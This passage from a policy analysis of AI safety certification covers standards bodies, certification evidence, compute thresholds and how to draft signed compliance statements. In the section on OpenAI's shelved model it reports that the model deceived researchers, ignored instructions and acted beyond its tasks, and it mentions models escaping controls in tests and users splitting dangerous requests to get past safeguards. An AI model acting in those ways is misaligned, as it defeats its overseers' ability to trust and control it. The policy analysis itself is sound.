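A 1 per cent limit on failures would barely slow down a patient attacker unless the developer also blocked users who kept trying. The right limit also depends on the harm, since one failure in a thousand might be tolerable for scam emails but far too many for nerve agents.

The result also depends on who makes the attempts. Birch may have hired experts who spent weeks looking for weaknesses, while Alder may have typed in blunt questions that almost any model would refuse. Birch's model could be safer, and Alder would benefit under the threshold from testing badly. If Alder's 300 attempts were all rewordings of one trick, they would provide little more evidence than one attempt. A legislature would therefore have to specify the test as well as the limit, but developers can train a model to pass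 a test they have seen. They can also pass by making the model refuse every question about chemistry, so the law might need a second limit on wrongful refusals.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers' safety frameworks typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Engineers in those industries can draw on decades of failure data for parts and systems, but nobody has comparable data on weapons built with help from AI.

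A threshold can be useful without being exactly right. A legislature could set a lenient threshold and give outside experts a fixed amount of time to test each model. Some dangerous models would pass, but a model that gave nerve agent instructions in one attempt out of ten would fail.

### Whether certified workplaces have fewer injuries

Workplace safety offers the best evidence that good process leads to better results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Because the standard requires only certain processes and procedures, it had been largely unknown whether certified workplaces were any safer.

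The study combined certification records from 1995 to 2016, supplied by some of the world's largest certifiers, with official injury data for individual US workplaces. It matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. The study estimated that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20 per cent, and cases serious enough to move someone to another job or restrict their work by 24 per cent.

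The workplaces that sought certification also started with fewer injuries than comparable ones. Researchers have to separate this selection effect from the effect of the standard, but someone reading a certificate doesn't need to, because certified workplaces were safer on average whatever the reason.

The evidence on ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, is weaker. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not, which is unsurprising because ISO 9001 is not mainly about injuries. The two studies used different methods, but together they suggest that a management standard helps most with the problem it targets. ISO/IEC 42001 targets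 AI risk in general, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce biological risk at a company that has not identified biological risk as a problem.

The injury findings apply best to AI failures that are frequent and noticeable, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information about refunds. Managers can count these failures, change something and count again. A frontier developer could go years without a catastrophe whether well or badly managed, so its managers would get no such feedback. Near misses, such as a model getting past its controls during a test, are probably the closest equivalent to workplace injuries, but only if the developer records them.

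### What ISO 14001 did for pollution

Researchers have studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, far more than the safety standards. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 peer-reviewed papers published between 1996 and 2015. The table shows some of their results.

| Subject | Papers | Share that found a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
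| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 100% |
| Rigour and effectiveness of environmental practices | 20 | 95% |
| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 92% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

The papers report more positive results for how companies manage the environment than for how much they pollute the air and water, as one would expect if the process objection is right. Energy is an exception, perhaps because saving energy also saves money. Companies have less financial incentive to test AI for safety, since testing costs money and may delay a release.

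Most of this evidence is also weak. Eighty-one per cent of the papers measured environmental impact by the opinions of people at the company, often the managers who ran the certified system. Only 14 per cent used databases of environmental impacts, and 17 per cent dealt with the risk that respondents would give flattering answers. Eleven papers reported that companies had adopted the standard superficially, often for the sake of their image.

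*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 studies that measured pollution or energy use directly. Eight found better results at certified companies, six found no significant difference, and two had mixed results. Even studies of similar data disagree. In 2005, Potoski and Prakash found larger cuts in toxic emissions at certified US plants than at uncertified ones, while King and colleagues found no significant link between certification and better performance across 7,899 US facilities.

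*Greener standards* analyses 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022 and finds that those that certified a larger share of their sites used less energy per unit of output. It describes this as an association, not proof of cause. The result needs some caution because most of the paper's simpler models, run on the same data, showed no significant link between certification and energy use. Its preferred model also gives an implausible long-run estimate: a company that went from certifying none of its sites to all of them would eventually cut its energy use per unit of output by more than 99 per cent.

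Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues (2020) pooled 53 studies covering 182,926 companies and found that ISO 14001 and a similar European scheme improved environmental performance overall. Pooling cannot remove a bias that many of the studies share, but a modest average benefit seems likely. For AI, this would justify treating a certificate as slight evidence in a developer's favour, but not presuming that a particular model is safe, because the average includes companies that adopted the standard only on paper.

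### Website trust seals

A certificate can even be a bad sign. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites using data from a firm called SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to websites to see how much junk email followed, and installed their downloads to look for spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy (5.4 per cent), compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type.

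Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe made it easy to get. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own reports. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it had not required any member to change anything in response to 3,416 complaints.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to get certified and that every successful one had to make changes first. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. More fundamentally, SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were judging different things, since TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send. Edelman accepts this, but argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. People could just as easily take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate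 as a general sign that an AI system is safe.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better. Only three of its 287 sites (about 1 per cent) were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, but it had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants, which suggests that thorough checking is hard to sell.

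Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to BBBOnLine's approach, because auditors look at evidence and accreditation bodies check the auditors. But the company still pays its certifier, as TRUSTe's members did. Edelman's test for whether a seal is informative also applies: trustworthy applicants must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of careful AI developers and 80 per cent of careless ones would get a certificate. Someone who thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should then raise the probability that it is careful from 50 per cent to only

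0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

If buyers come to expect every developer to have a certificate, the two rates will move closer together and the certificate will become even less informative.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had a certified quality system while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The gel was cheaper and more dangerous than the medical grade (Hielard and Taix, 2018). According to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), PIP had appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit the system, but the French authorities did not establish what was in the implants until 2010.

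TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that a French court held TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros, but that an appeals court cleared it two years later. France's highest court ordered a retrial in 2018, and the litigation continued.

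In a German patient's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that EU law had not given the certifier, TÜV, a general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. TÜV had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the legal requirements. Yet purchase records or a laboratory test of a few implants could have exposed the fraud, so a certifier could meet its general legal duties and still not discover what the product contained.

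The PIP case shows that an audit of a management system can miss deliberate deception when the company controls what the auditors see. It is only one case, so it can't be used to estimate how often certified companies cheat. An AI developer could show its auditors the test results for one version of a model and sell a different one, or weaken a safeguard between audits because it costs too much to run.

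AI auditors have one advantage over TÜV because they can open an ordinary customer account and test the product thousands of times without telling the developer. The EU now requires certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years, but a model can change every month, so an AI law would need much more frequent checks. Customer accounts would not help auditors test models that only the developer's staff can use.

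### Evidence on AI developers' safety frameworks

Recent research on frontier AI mostly examines what developers have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores could help an officer find gaps in a company's framework before signing a statement about it. But the scores are based on the documents, so a developer could score well without following its framework.

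The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated content, and worst on protecting model weights from theft. This pattern is discouraging for attestations, because outsiders can see a watermark but have to take a company's word for most of its security.

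The 2026 edition of the report adds that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply with their frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and there are no standardised external audits. Without good data, researchers cannot easily test whether compliance leads to better evaluation results or fewer incidents.

A useful study would record each developer's compliance first and then compare it with later results on a shared set of tests. With only twelve developers, however, researchers could easily miss a real but moderate effect, because the correlation between compliance and results would have to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Incident counts would be harder to interpret than test results, since an open developer may report more incidents than a secretive one with worse safeguards. OpenAI had signed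 the EU Code before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but this single case does not show whether the Code prevents such incidents, because nobody knows how many OpenAI would have had without it.

### A standard that stopped a release

Companies' safety procedures can stop a launch as well as produce paperwork, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

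Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had good reason to want to sell the model, since people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

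OpenAI had already made some work conditional on test results. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so even the company's own staff were supposed to wait for the result. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" is a demanding test because uncertainty counts against the developer, as it does under the 1 per cent limit in the example of Alder and Birch.

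These decisions partly support the defenders of process, since running the tests and acting on the results required a process. But the process mattered because the model could fail the tests. An officer at OpenAI could have attested that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standard. That attestation would be better evidence of a working standard than a statement that the company has a procedure for approving releases.

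The case is still a limited precedent. OpenAI set the bar and judged the results itself, and it could set a lower bar for a later model. It had also launched three other models that month, so it probably lost less by cancelling this one than a developer with a single product would have. A rival with the same test results and less money might have lowered its bar slightly so that it could release the model. A bar for release also does not prevent harm that a model does during testing, as OpenAI had found in July.

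## Who writes the standards and how quickly they age

OpenAI set its own bar for safety for GPT-6.1 Astra. A recognised standard should prevent that, but AI companies help to write the standards too. The SEC's first test of a benchmark was that it must be free from bias, and a standard shaped by the companies it will be used to assess may fail that test. Standards can also become outdated, because developers release models much faster than standards bodies revise documents. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, since consulting more people to reduce bias usually takes longer.

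### Counting the members of the EU's AI committee

JTC 21, the committee that writes the European standards for the AI Act, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one. It identified 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
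| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles. They added others whom LinkedIn posts described as involved, and a few from sources such as conference biographies. They could not confirm every membership, and they acknowledge the list is incomplete. Euronews (2025) left out these caveats and described the 143 as the members taking part in the committee.

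The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, and everyone on the list was a member, companies and consultancies had between 39 per cent of the seats (if none of the 57 missing people worked for them) and 68 per cent (if all of them did). Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But a consultant who sells advice on AI standards has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on JTC 21, so the 55 per cent could easily be too high.

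A later survey, which JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025, appears to contradict the count. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was the majority.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in the table counted as independents, companies' share would fall to 38 per cent, leaving 62 per cent for everyone else. The Commission's reply does not define "independents" or give a response rate, and the results are on a platform closed to the public. Neither figure is therefore reliable enough to quote as the committee's composition.

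### Who votes and who writes

Membership of JTC 21 is only a rough guide to influence. Its experts speak for themselves in the working groups, but national delegations cast the votes, following positions agreed in committees at home. Some national bodies publish their committees' members, and these lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the committees in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit. Civil society made up 4 per cent of the French committee and held two of the 89 British seats.

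A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries back the same view, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, according to the report. These delegation heads have to present the position their national committee agreed on, but they can still influence how a meeting goes.

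These numbers understate the role of small organisations. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286, the new quality management standard, from the beginning. None of the three organisations has a vote. The EU funds them all, and ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of every kind.

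The history of EN 18286 is the best available test of whether large companies get the text they want. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international AI committee described "a big push" from large US technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the JTC 21 editor for the same subject. Other members objected that it did not fit the Act, and the committee eventually agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The push failed. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and EN 18286 is a different document, but the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

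The committee also disagreed about the definition of risk. According to the same expert, the usual ISO definition would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits. Nobody on the international committee had challenged this until the question came up in JTC 21. An officer who cites an international standard should therefore read its definitions with particular care, because the committee that wrote them may have included few people likely to object.

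### What the Commission's check can catch

The Commission defends industry's presence as "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and says it checks a standard before giving it legal effect. Both points have some force. People who have never tested a large AI system would struggle to write a good test for one, and companies are the main users of the standards. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 also shows that its check can have consequences.

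The Commission's check works best where the law is clear. If the Act requires a company to keep logs and the standard omits them, the Commission will probably notice. But the Act also requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", without defining the word. Suppose the committee could reasonably allow a hiring tool to wrongly reject qualified women either 2 or 8 per cent more often than qualified men. The Commission can check whether the standard is precise and consistent with the Act, but either figure might pass. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere in technical content once a standard meets the law's objectives. Who sits on the committee therefore matters most for choices like this one, because the Commission's review may leave the committee's decision unchanged.

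Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open up minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests. The case, 1974/2025/MIK, is separate from the Ombudsman's inquiry into the Code of Practice and energy use.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that the rules for its own expert groups, which the complaint took as a model, would not suit standards bodies. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so the same rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts, but a weak one for hiding who they are, since disclosure would exclude nobody. The Commission also argued against disclosure on the grounds that drafts and minutes are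 not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was not fully satisfied, and in April she wrote to the Commission's president to arrange a meeting about what legal means the Commission had for requiring more openness. Her letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), points out that the Court of Justice has ruled only on access to finished standards and has not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes or lists of participants.

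Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and found that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and suggested several ways to do so. The headline of the Ombudsman's news release two days later mentions only the request for transparency, so someone reading it could easily think she had upheld the complaint.

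The decision concerns how the Commission supervises the process. It does not certify that the standards are free from bias or change the legal effect of EN 18286. An officer can cite that standard without knowing who wrote it. A legislature choosing a benchmark has more reason to find out, but it cannot get a full answer for this committee.

### Who drafted the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice came from a different process, in which independent chairs wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions.

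AI developers had an advantage over other participants because the chairs and vice-chairs met them in dedicated workshops that the others did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory called the process at least as industry-friendly as standard-setting and predicted that model providers would do most of the work. Kroet reported in 2025 that other campaigners had complained about the consultancies that supported the chairs.

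The prediction dates from before the second half of the drafting, and the final text only partly supports it. A Code written to suit developers would probably not have required them to test for four named risks, give outside evaluators access and send unredacted reports to a regulator. Meta refused to sign because, in its view, the Code went further than the law. But the Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the choice developers would most want to keep. The chairs may have left it open because nobody could agree on a figure, so the outcome alone does not prove that the workshops influenced it. Published minutes would have helped settle this.

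NIST's framework avoids most of this difficulty because a government agency wrote it and took public comments. But agencies answer to whichever administration is in office. The White House has told NIST which subjects to remove from the next edition, so a state that adopts the framework also accepts some of the federal government's political choices. Frontier AI frameworks are at the other extreme, since each developer writes its own.

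### Slow standards and fast models

OpenAI alone launched three models in September 2026, and no standards body works at anything like this speed.

| Document | Time to write | Age in early December 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | About two years from Congress's instruction | Nearly four years | Still under way at the end of August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | About three years is usual for an ISO standard | Three years | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |
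| EN 18286:2026 | Three years and two months from the Commission's first request | Five months | None yet |
| EU Code of Practice | About eight months from first draft to final text | Seventeen months | The AI Office can encourage updates |
| A developer's own framework | Up to the developer | Varies | At any time, with a published justification within 30 days under SB 53 |

The two quickest documents in the table are also the ones where developers had the most privileged access or complete control. But openness does not explain all of the delay in Europe. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 because the companies preferred international standards. That is speculation about motives, but the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 certainly delayed the committee.

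Age also matters less for some requirements than for others. The SEC endorsed COSO's framework for financial controls in 2003, when the text was eleven years old, and COSO did not revise it until 2013. A requirement to appoint someone to oversee risk, or to have management review an audit, can last for decades, but a list of tricks that testers should try on a model may be out of date in months. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework contain few specific tests, which is partly why they age slowly.

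### Where the EU standards stand

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to a timetable from the Council of the EU, the new request in 2025 moved that deadline to August 2026, the month the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Even if the committee had delivered everything on the last permitted day, companies would have had no time to adapt.

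CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the standards bodies took in October 2025. If a draft passes the public enquiry, they can publish it without the usual formal vote and leave comments for the next version. This saves months but removes a stage at which national bodies could reject the final text. Even if someone spots a loophole during the enquiry, companies may be able to use it until the standard is revised.

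The delay has already changed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists the late standards among the reasons companies' compliance burden was heavier than expected. National authorities were also late in setting up their arrangements for enforcement and conformity assessment.

By early December 2026, EN 18286 on quality management was the only standard cited for the Act. The others are still on their way:

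- **Risk management.** The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026.
- **Cybersecurity.** The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) also went out for enquiry in May, and a standards catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date. The Commission would then still have to assess and cite it.
- **Trustworthiness.** A standard in more than one part is still in development.

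The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. A signer could misread the first number, because it includes documents that give no presumption of conformity, such as a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, cannot yet claim the presumption for how it assesses the tool's risks, even though that assessment is one of the main things its quality management system is supposed to organise.

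The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposals from October would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Companies could also use interim documents to support claims of conformity, and standards bodies would have new duties on transparency and participation. Parliament and the Council still have to agree. Four years would be a real improvement for batteries or building products, which the proposals also cover, but it is still slow for AI, given that ChatGPT had only just been released four years ago.

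### A threshold that frontier models slipped under

Numbers in a law can go out of date as quickly as standards do. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it lets the regulator raise that figure. This is presumably because frontier models are likely to need more and more computing power, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover unremarkable models too.

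The opposite problem has occurred first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He explained that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in model capabilities.

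Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose a developer trained a model in December 2025 with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. A year later, it could match that model with

3 × 10^26 / 6 = 5 × 10^25 operations,

which is half the threshold. If it used 9 × 10^25 operations, the new model would be as capable as one trained with 5.4 × 10^26 operations using the old methods. The stronger model would fall outside the Act, while the weaker one stayed inside.

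To keep covering models as capable as those it covered at the start, the regulator would have to lower the threshold every year. After *t* years the right figure would be

10^26 / 6^*t*,

or about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The sixfold rate is only an estimate, and a regulator should not write it into law. But any substantial improvement in algorithms pushes in the same direction, and a power to raise the figure is no help.

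An officer's statement that "we assessed every model that the Act covers" could be true even if the company had assessed none of its best models. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they usually have to estimate how much computing power a developer used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, so an outsider might assume that the Act covered a model when it did not.

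Computing power still has advantages as a test of coverage. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a model cannot reduce it by deliberately performing badly. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A test based on capabilities is closer to what legislators care about, but the developer learns the result only after building the model, and benchmarks become too easy over time.

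The EU combines the two. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold as algorithms improve, and can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The presumption would cover the 5 × 10^25 model in the example, but a developer whose model is below the threshold cannot be sure that the model will stay unregulated. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could reduce that uncertainty by covering each large developer's most capable model, however much computing power it used, because the developer would nearly always know which model that was.

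### What each way of updating costs the signer

Legislators can keep a benchmark current in several ways, and each creates a different kind of uncertainty for the officer who signs. Suppose a standard requires tests for biological risk but covers only single conversations, so it misses the earlier example of users who get round a model's safeguards by splitting a dangerous request across several. On 1 September the standards body publishes a new edition that adds tests for split requests. The officer's yearly statement of conformity is due on 15 September.

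If the law makes a dated reference to the old edition, the officer can sign as planned, knowing exactly what the statement means and that nobody can change its meaning later. The public bears the risk, because the statement stays true however many people learn the trick. If the standard is only evidence of care, the officer is also less secure than it seems, since a court could ask why the company ignored a newer edition that its competitors had read.

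**If the reference is to the standard "as amended",** the officer now needs results from the new tests within two weeks. If the tests take 20 business days, the minimum that the EU Code suggests for most tests, the officer cannot truthfully sign on time. The company has done nothing wrong, but whether its officer can sign depends on a publication date that someone else chose. The Texas defence has this weakness. The EU Code's "state of the art" wording is even harder on a signer, because the requirement can change without any announcement.

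A regulator could review the text every January and bring any changes into force on a fixed date. The officer could then plan for them, and would be uncertain only about what next year's text will contain. California has a milder version of this in SB 53, which from 2027 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, but leaves any changes to the legislature.

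A yearly review does not keep the text perfectly fresh. If *L* is the time between the end of drafting and the date the text takes effect, and *R* is the time between revisions, the average age of the text in force is

*L* + *R*/2.

EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. With the same delay, a text revised every year would be nine months old on average, and fifteen months old just before its replacement. A text revised every five years would average 33 months. Revising more often lowers the average age much more than speeding up the last stage of approval.

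The law can accept both editions for a transition period. COSO did this when it revised its framework for financial controls in May 2013, keeping the old version available until 15 December 2014 and asking companies to disclose which one they had used. The officer in the example could sign under the old edition in September and the new one the following year. This shifts the uncertainty to the reader, who cannot tell what "we conform to the standard" means unless the statement names the edition. Nineteen months was reasonable for accounting controls, but even six would be hard to defend if the old edition did not cover a known way of getting weapons advice out of a model.

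**Loss of a verifier's licence.** A law that licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) can let the regulator revoke a licence when an IVO's methods become obsolete. Legislators then don't have to write the tests themselves, and an IVO that still checked only single conversations would have a strong reason to update its methods. But the officer has little control over whether an IVO loses its licence. If the IVO approved the company's safeguards in June and lost its licence on 10 September, the officer can still truthfully report the June approval, but may no longer be able to claim that the company has a valid assessment. Finding a new IVO could take months if there are only a few. The law should specify whether earlier assessments remain valid and how long a developer has to replace them. It should also require a warning before revocation, since experts could disagree about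 whether a method is obsolete.

A legislature can use different methods for different parts of the benchmark. It could refer to a dated edition of ISO/IEC 42001 for duties that change slowly, such as internal audits, and put the tests for dangerous capabilities in a separate schedule that a regulator reviews every year. After an urgent discovery, the regulator could add a test between reviews and give developers perhaps 30 business days to run it. An officer whose statement fell due within those 30 days would sign against the existing schedule and disclose that the new test was outstanding.

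## How to write a certificate that cites a standard

Banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed by New York State must sign a yearly statement telling the Department of Financial Services whether they followed its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500. The statement lets them report work they haven't finished. It is a good starting point for an AI certificate because the Department has taken enforcement action against companies whose statements were wrong.

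### New York's choice of two statements

Under section 500.17(b), as revised by the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), a firm files one of two statements by 15 April:

- A certification states that the firm "materially complied" with the rule during the previous calendar year.
- An acknowledgement states that it did not. The firm must identify every section it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either give a timeline for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them.

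The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign whichever statement they choose. Until 2023 the rule provided only for the certification, which put an honest officer at a firm with a known gap in an awkward position. The amendment also changed the tense. Firms used to certify in the present tense that they were "in compliance", although the statement was supposed to cover the previous year.

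A certification needs data and documents good enough to "accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance. The firm keeps them for five years and hands them over on request, but does not file them.

The word "materially" leaves room for judgement. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Cybersecurity Resource Center* tells firms to consider whether a failure was significant in their overall circumstances. Never having done a risk assessment is a material failure. A brief, accidental lapse with little or no effect probably is not, although several small failures can add up to a material one. The firm must keep a record of the reasons for its decision.

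The form has no line for naming a standard, because the rule itself is the benchmark. Outside frameworks matter mainly when the Department sets a penalty, since it must consider how far a firm's policies are consistent with recognised cybersecurity frameworks "such as NIST". Anyone who adapts the form for AI therefore has to add a line naming the standard.

### A false certification and what made it false

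The insurers First Unum and Paul Revere certified that they complied with the NYDFS cybersecurity rule for 2018, although they had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication for email. Since March 2018 the rule had required this second proof of identity, on top of a password, for access to a firm's internal network from outside. A phishing attack exposed customers' data before the insurers finished the work on 29 August 2019. In May 2021 they agreed to pay $1.8 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *NYDFS Fines First Unum and Paul Revere Insurance Companies $1.8 Million* (2021).

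The rule would have accepted another control that was about as secure if the chief information security officer had approved it in writing, but the insurers had no such approval. A company that departs from a standard for a good reason should therefore record the reason at the time, because it may be unable to prove it later.

The New York State Department of Financial Services inferred directly from the missing control that the insurers' statement was false. The form then in force, the *Certification of Compliance*, included the qualifier "to the best of" the signer's knowledge, but this did not protect the insurers. The case settled, so no court considered whether it should have.

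First Unum suffered a second attack in 2019. By then it had multi-factor authentication, but a configuration error let some outside addresses bypass it. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* notes that First Unum had again certified compliance. But the Department found false certification only for 2018, so the case doesn't settle whether a control that exists but doesn't work makes a certificate false. Someone drafting an AI safety certificate can avoid the question by stating separately that a safeguard exists, that it was running, and how it performed in tests.

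The penalty also covered the security failures. So did the $3 million that National Securities Corporation paid a month earlier, in the first case over a false certification. Neither figure shows what the false statement alone cost. In the First Unum case, the companies paid, not the people who had signed.

### Seven steps from a slogan to a certificate

Consider an invented developer called Rowan. It sells a model, R4, to businesses, and has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for that work. It also offers R4 to the public through a chat app, which the ISO certificate does not cover. Its staff are using an unreleased model, R5. Rowan has signed the EU Code of Practice, and in August it was late with one incident report. The chief executive proposes to sign this:

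> "Our AI is safe and complies with recognised standards."

A checker could not show that this statement is false. "Our AI" might or might not include R5, "safe" has no stated limit, and "recognised standards" could be any documents the company chooses. If R4 gave a customer instructions for making a nerve agent, Rowan could reply that the model was still safe on the whole, or that it had meant a different standard. The drafter can fix the statement in seven steps.

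1. Name the document, its version and its clauses. Rowan's statement becomes: "Rowan's AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and Rowan met Commitment 9, on incident reports, of the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice of 10 July 2025." The word "safe" has gone because neither document sets a level of safety. A test result will replace it. "Our" has gone too, because in a signed statement "we" can mean either the company or the people signing.

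2. Name the models and activities. The claim about ISO/IEC 42001 has to follow the scope statement on the ISO certificate, so it covers R4 for businesses only. The claim about incident reports has to cover the chat app as well, since the Code doesn't excuse incidents that involve the public. One general scope line at the top would therefore be wrong for one claim or the other. The certificate should also name what it leaves out, which here is R5.

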